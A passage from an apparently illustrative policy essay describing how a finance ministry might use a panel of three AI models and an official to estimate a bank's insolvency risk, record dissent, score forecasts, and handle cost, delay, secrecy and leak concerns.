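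On Saturday morning, the team opens the first two sets of answers. The last column shows the estimates after an inquiry later that day.

| Estimated risk of insolvency | With the bank's presentation | Without it | After the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Kimi | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Ergo | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Official | 25% | – | 50% |

The median of the models' first risk estimates is 20%, which favours the guarantee. But the two low estimates depend on the bank's claim that its property loans are worth nearly their full value, and Ergo had found a memo in the archive showing that the valuations predate a fall in office rents. The team sends supervisors to revalue the ten largest loans instead of voting on who is right, and the supervisors find serious losses. The team then gives fresh runs of all three models everything the separate searches found, because models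 that each held part of the evidence shared it poorly in debate. At a 50% risk, the guarantee has an expected cost of €3 billion, so closing the bank saves €1 billion on average.

**Recording the dissent.** Mistral's model still recommends the guarantee, on the grounds that closing one bank could cause runs on two others and make closure cost far more than €2 billion. The official quotes this objection on the first page, where the minister is much more likely to see it than on page 84. Beside it, the official lists a sign that would show the objection was right, such as either of the other two banks losing 5% of its deposits within a week. The minister chooses closure but has the central bank prepare emergency loans for the other two.

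A year later, the liquidator knows the size of the bank's losses, and the ministry scores the official's and the models' estimates against it. The ministry will never know what the guarantee would have done, so it also scores predictions it can check, such as the withdrawals from the other two banks. It can't learn much from one case about which adviser is better, since an event with a 15% chance sometimes happens. The case is mainly useful as an addition to the file of past decisions that the ministry uses to test its panel.

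### Cost, delay, secrecy and leaks

The weekend costs little more than staff time. The main expense is keeping three large models ready, perhaps €1 million a year. If the ministry used the panel only for one such decision every ten years, the panel would need just over a 1% chance of preventing a €1 billion mistake to pay for itself. The same preparation would be a waste for small decisions.

Delay is a more serious objection. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and few ministries could revalue loans that quickly. If it had only three hours, the ministry could cut the procedure down to the official's written estimate, one answer from each adviser and a phone call about the largest disagreement. It should set the deadline at the start so that nobody can use the procedure to put off an unwelcome choice.

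If the ministry hosts its own models for secrecy, it can't use the strongest commercial ones. It can use those in quieter times to prepare a checklist for telling an insolvent bank from one that is only short of cash. It shouldn't ask them even a general version of that question on the Friday, because sudden questions about bank failures from a finance ministry's account would suggest that a bank was in trouble.

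The written record could leak. If a note putting the risk of insolvency at 55% got out on Saturday, it could cause the run that the ministry is trying to prevent. Keeping the answers on an isolated machine and limiting who can read them would help, though more records still mean more that can leak. A minister may also prefer to have no dissent on file in case the decision goes badly. Parliament could deal with that by requiring the procedure for guarantees above a certain size and fixing a date for publishing the record once the bank's affairs are settled.
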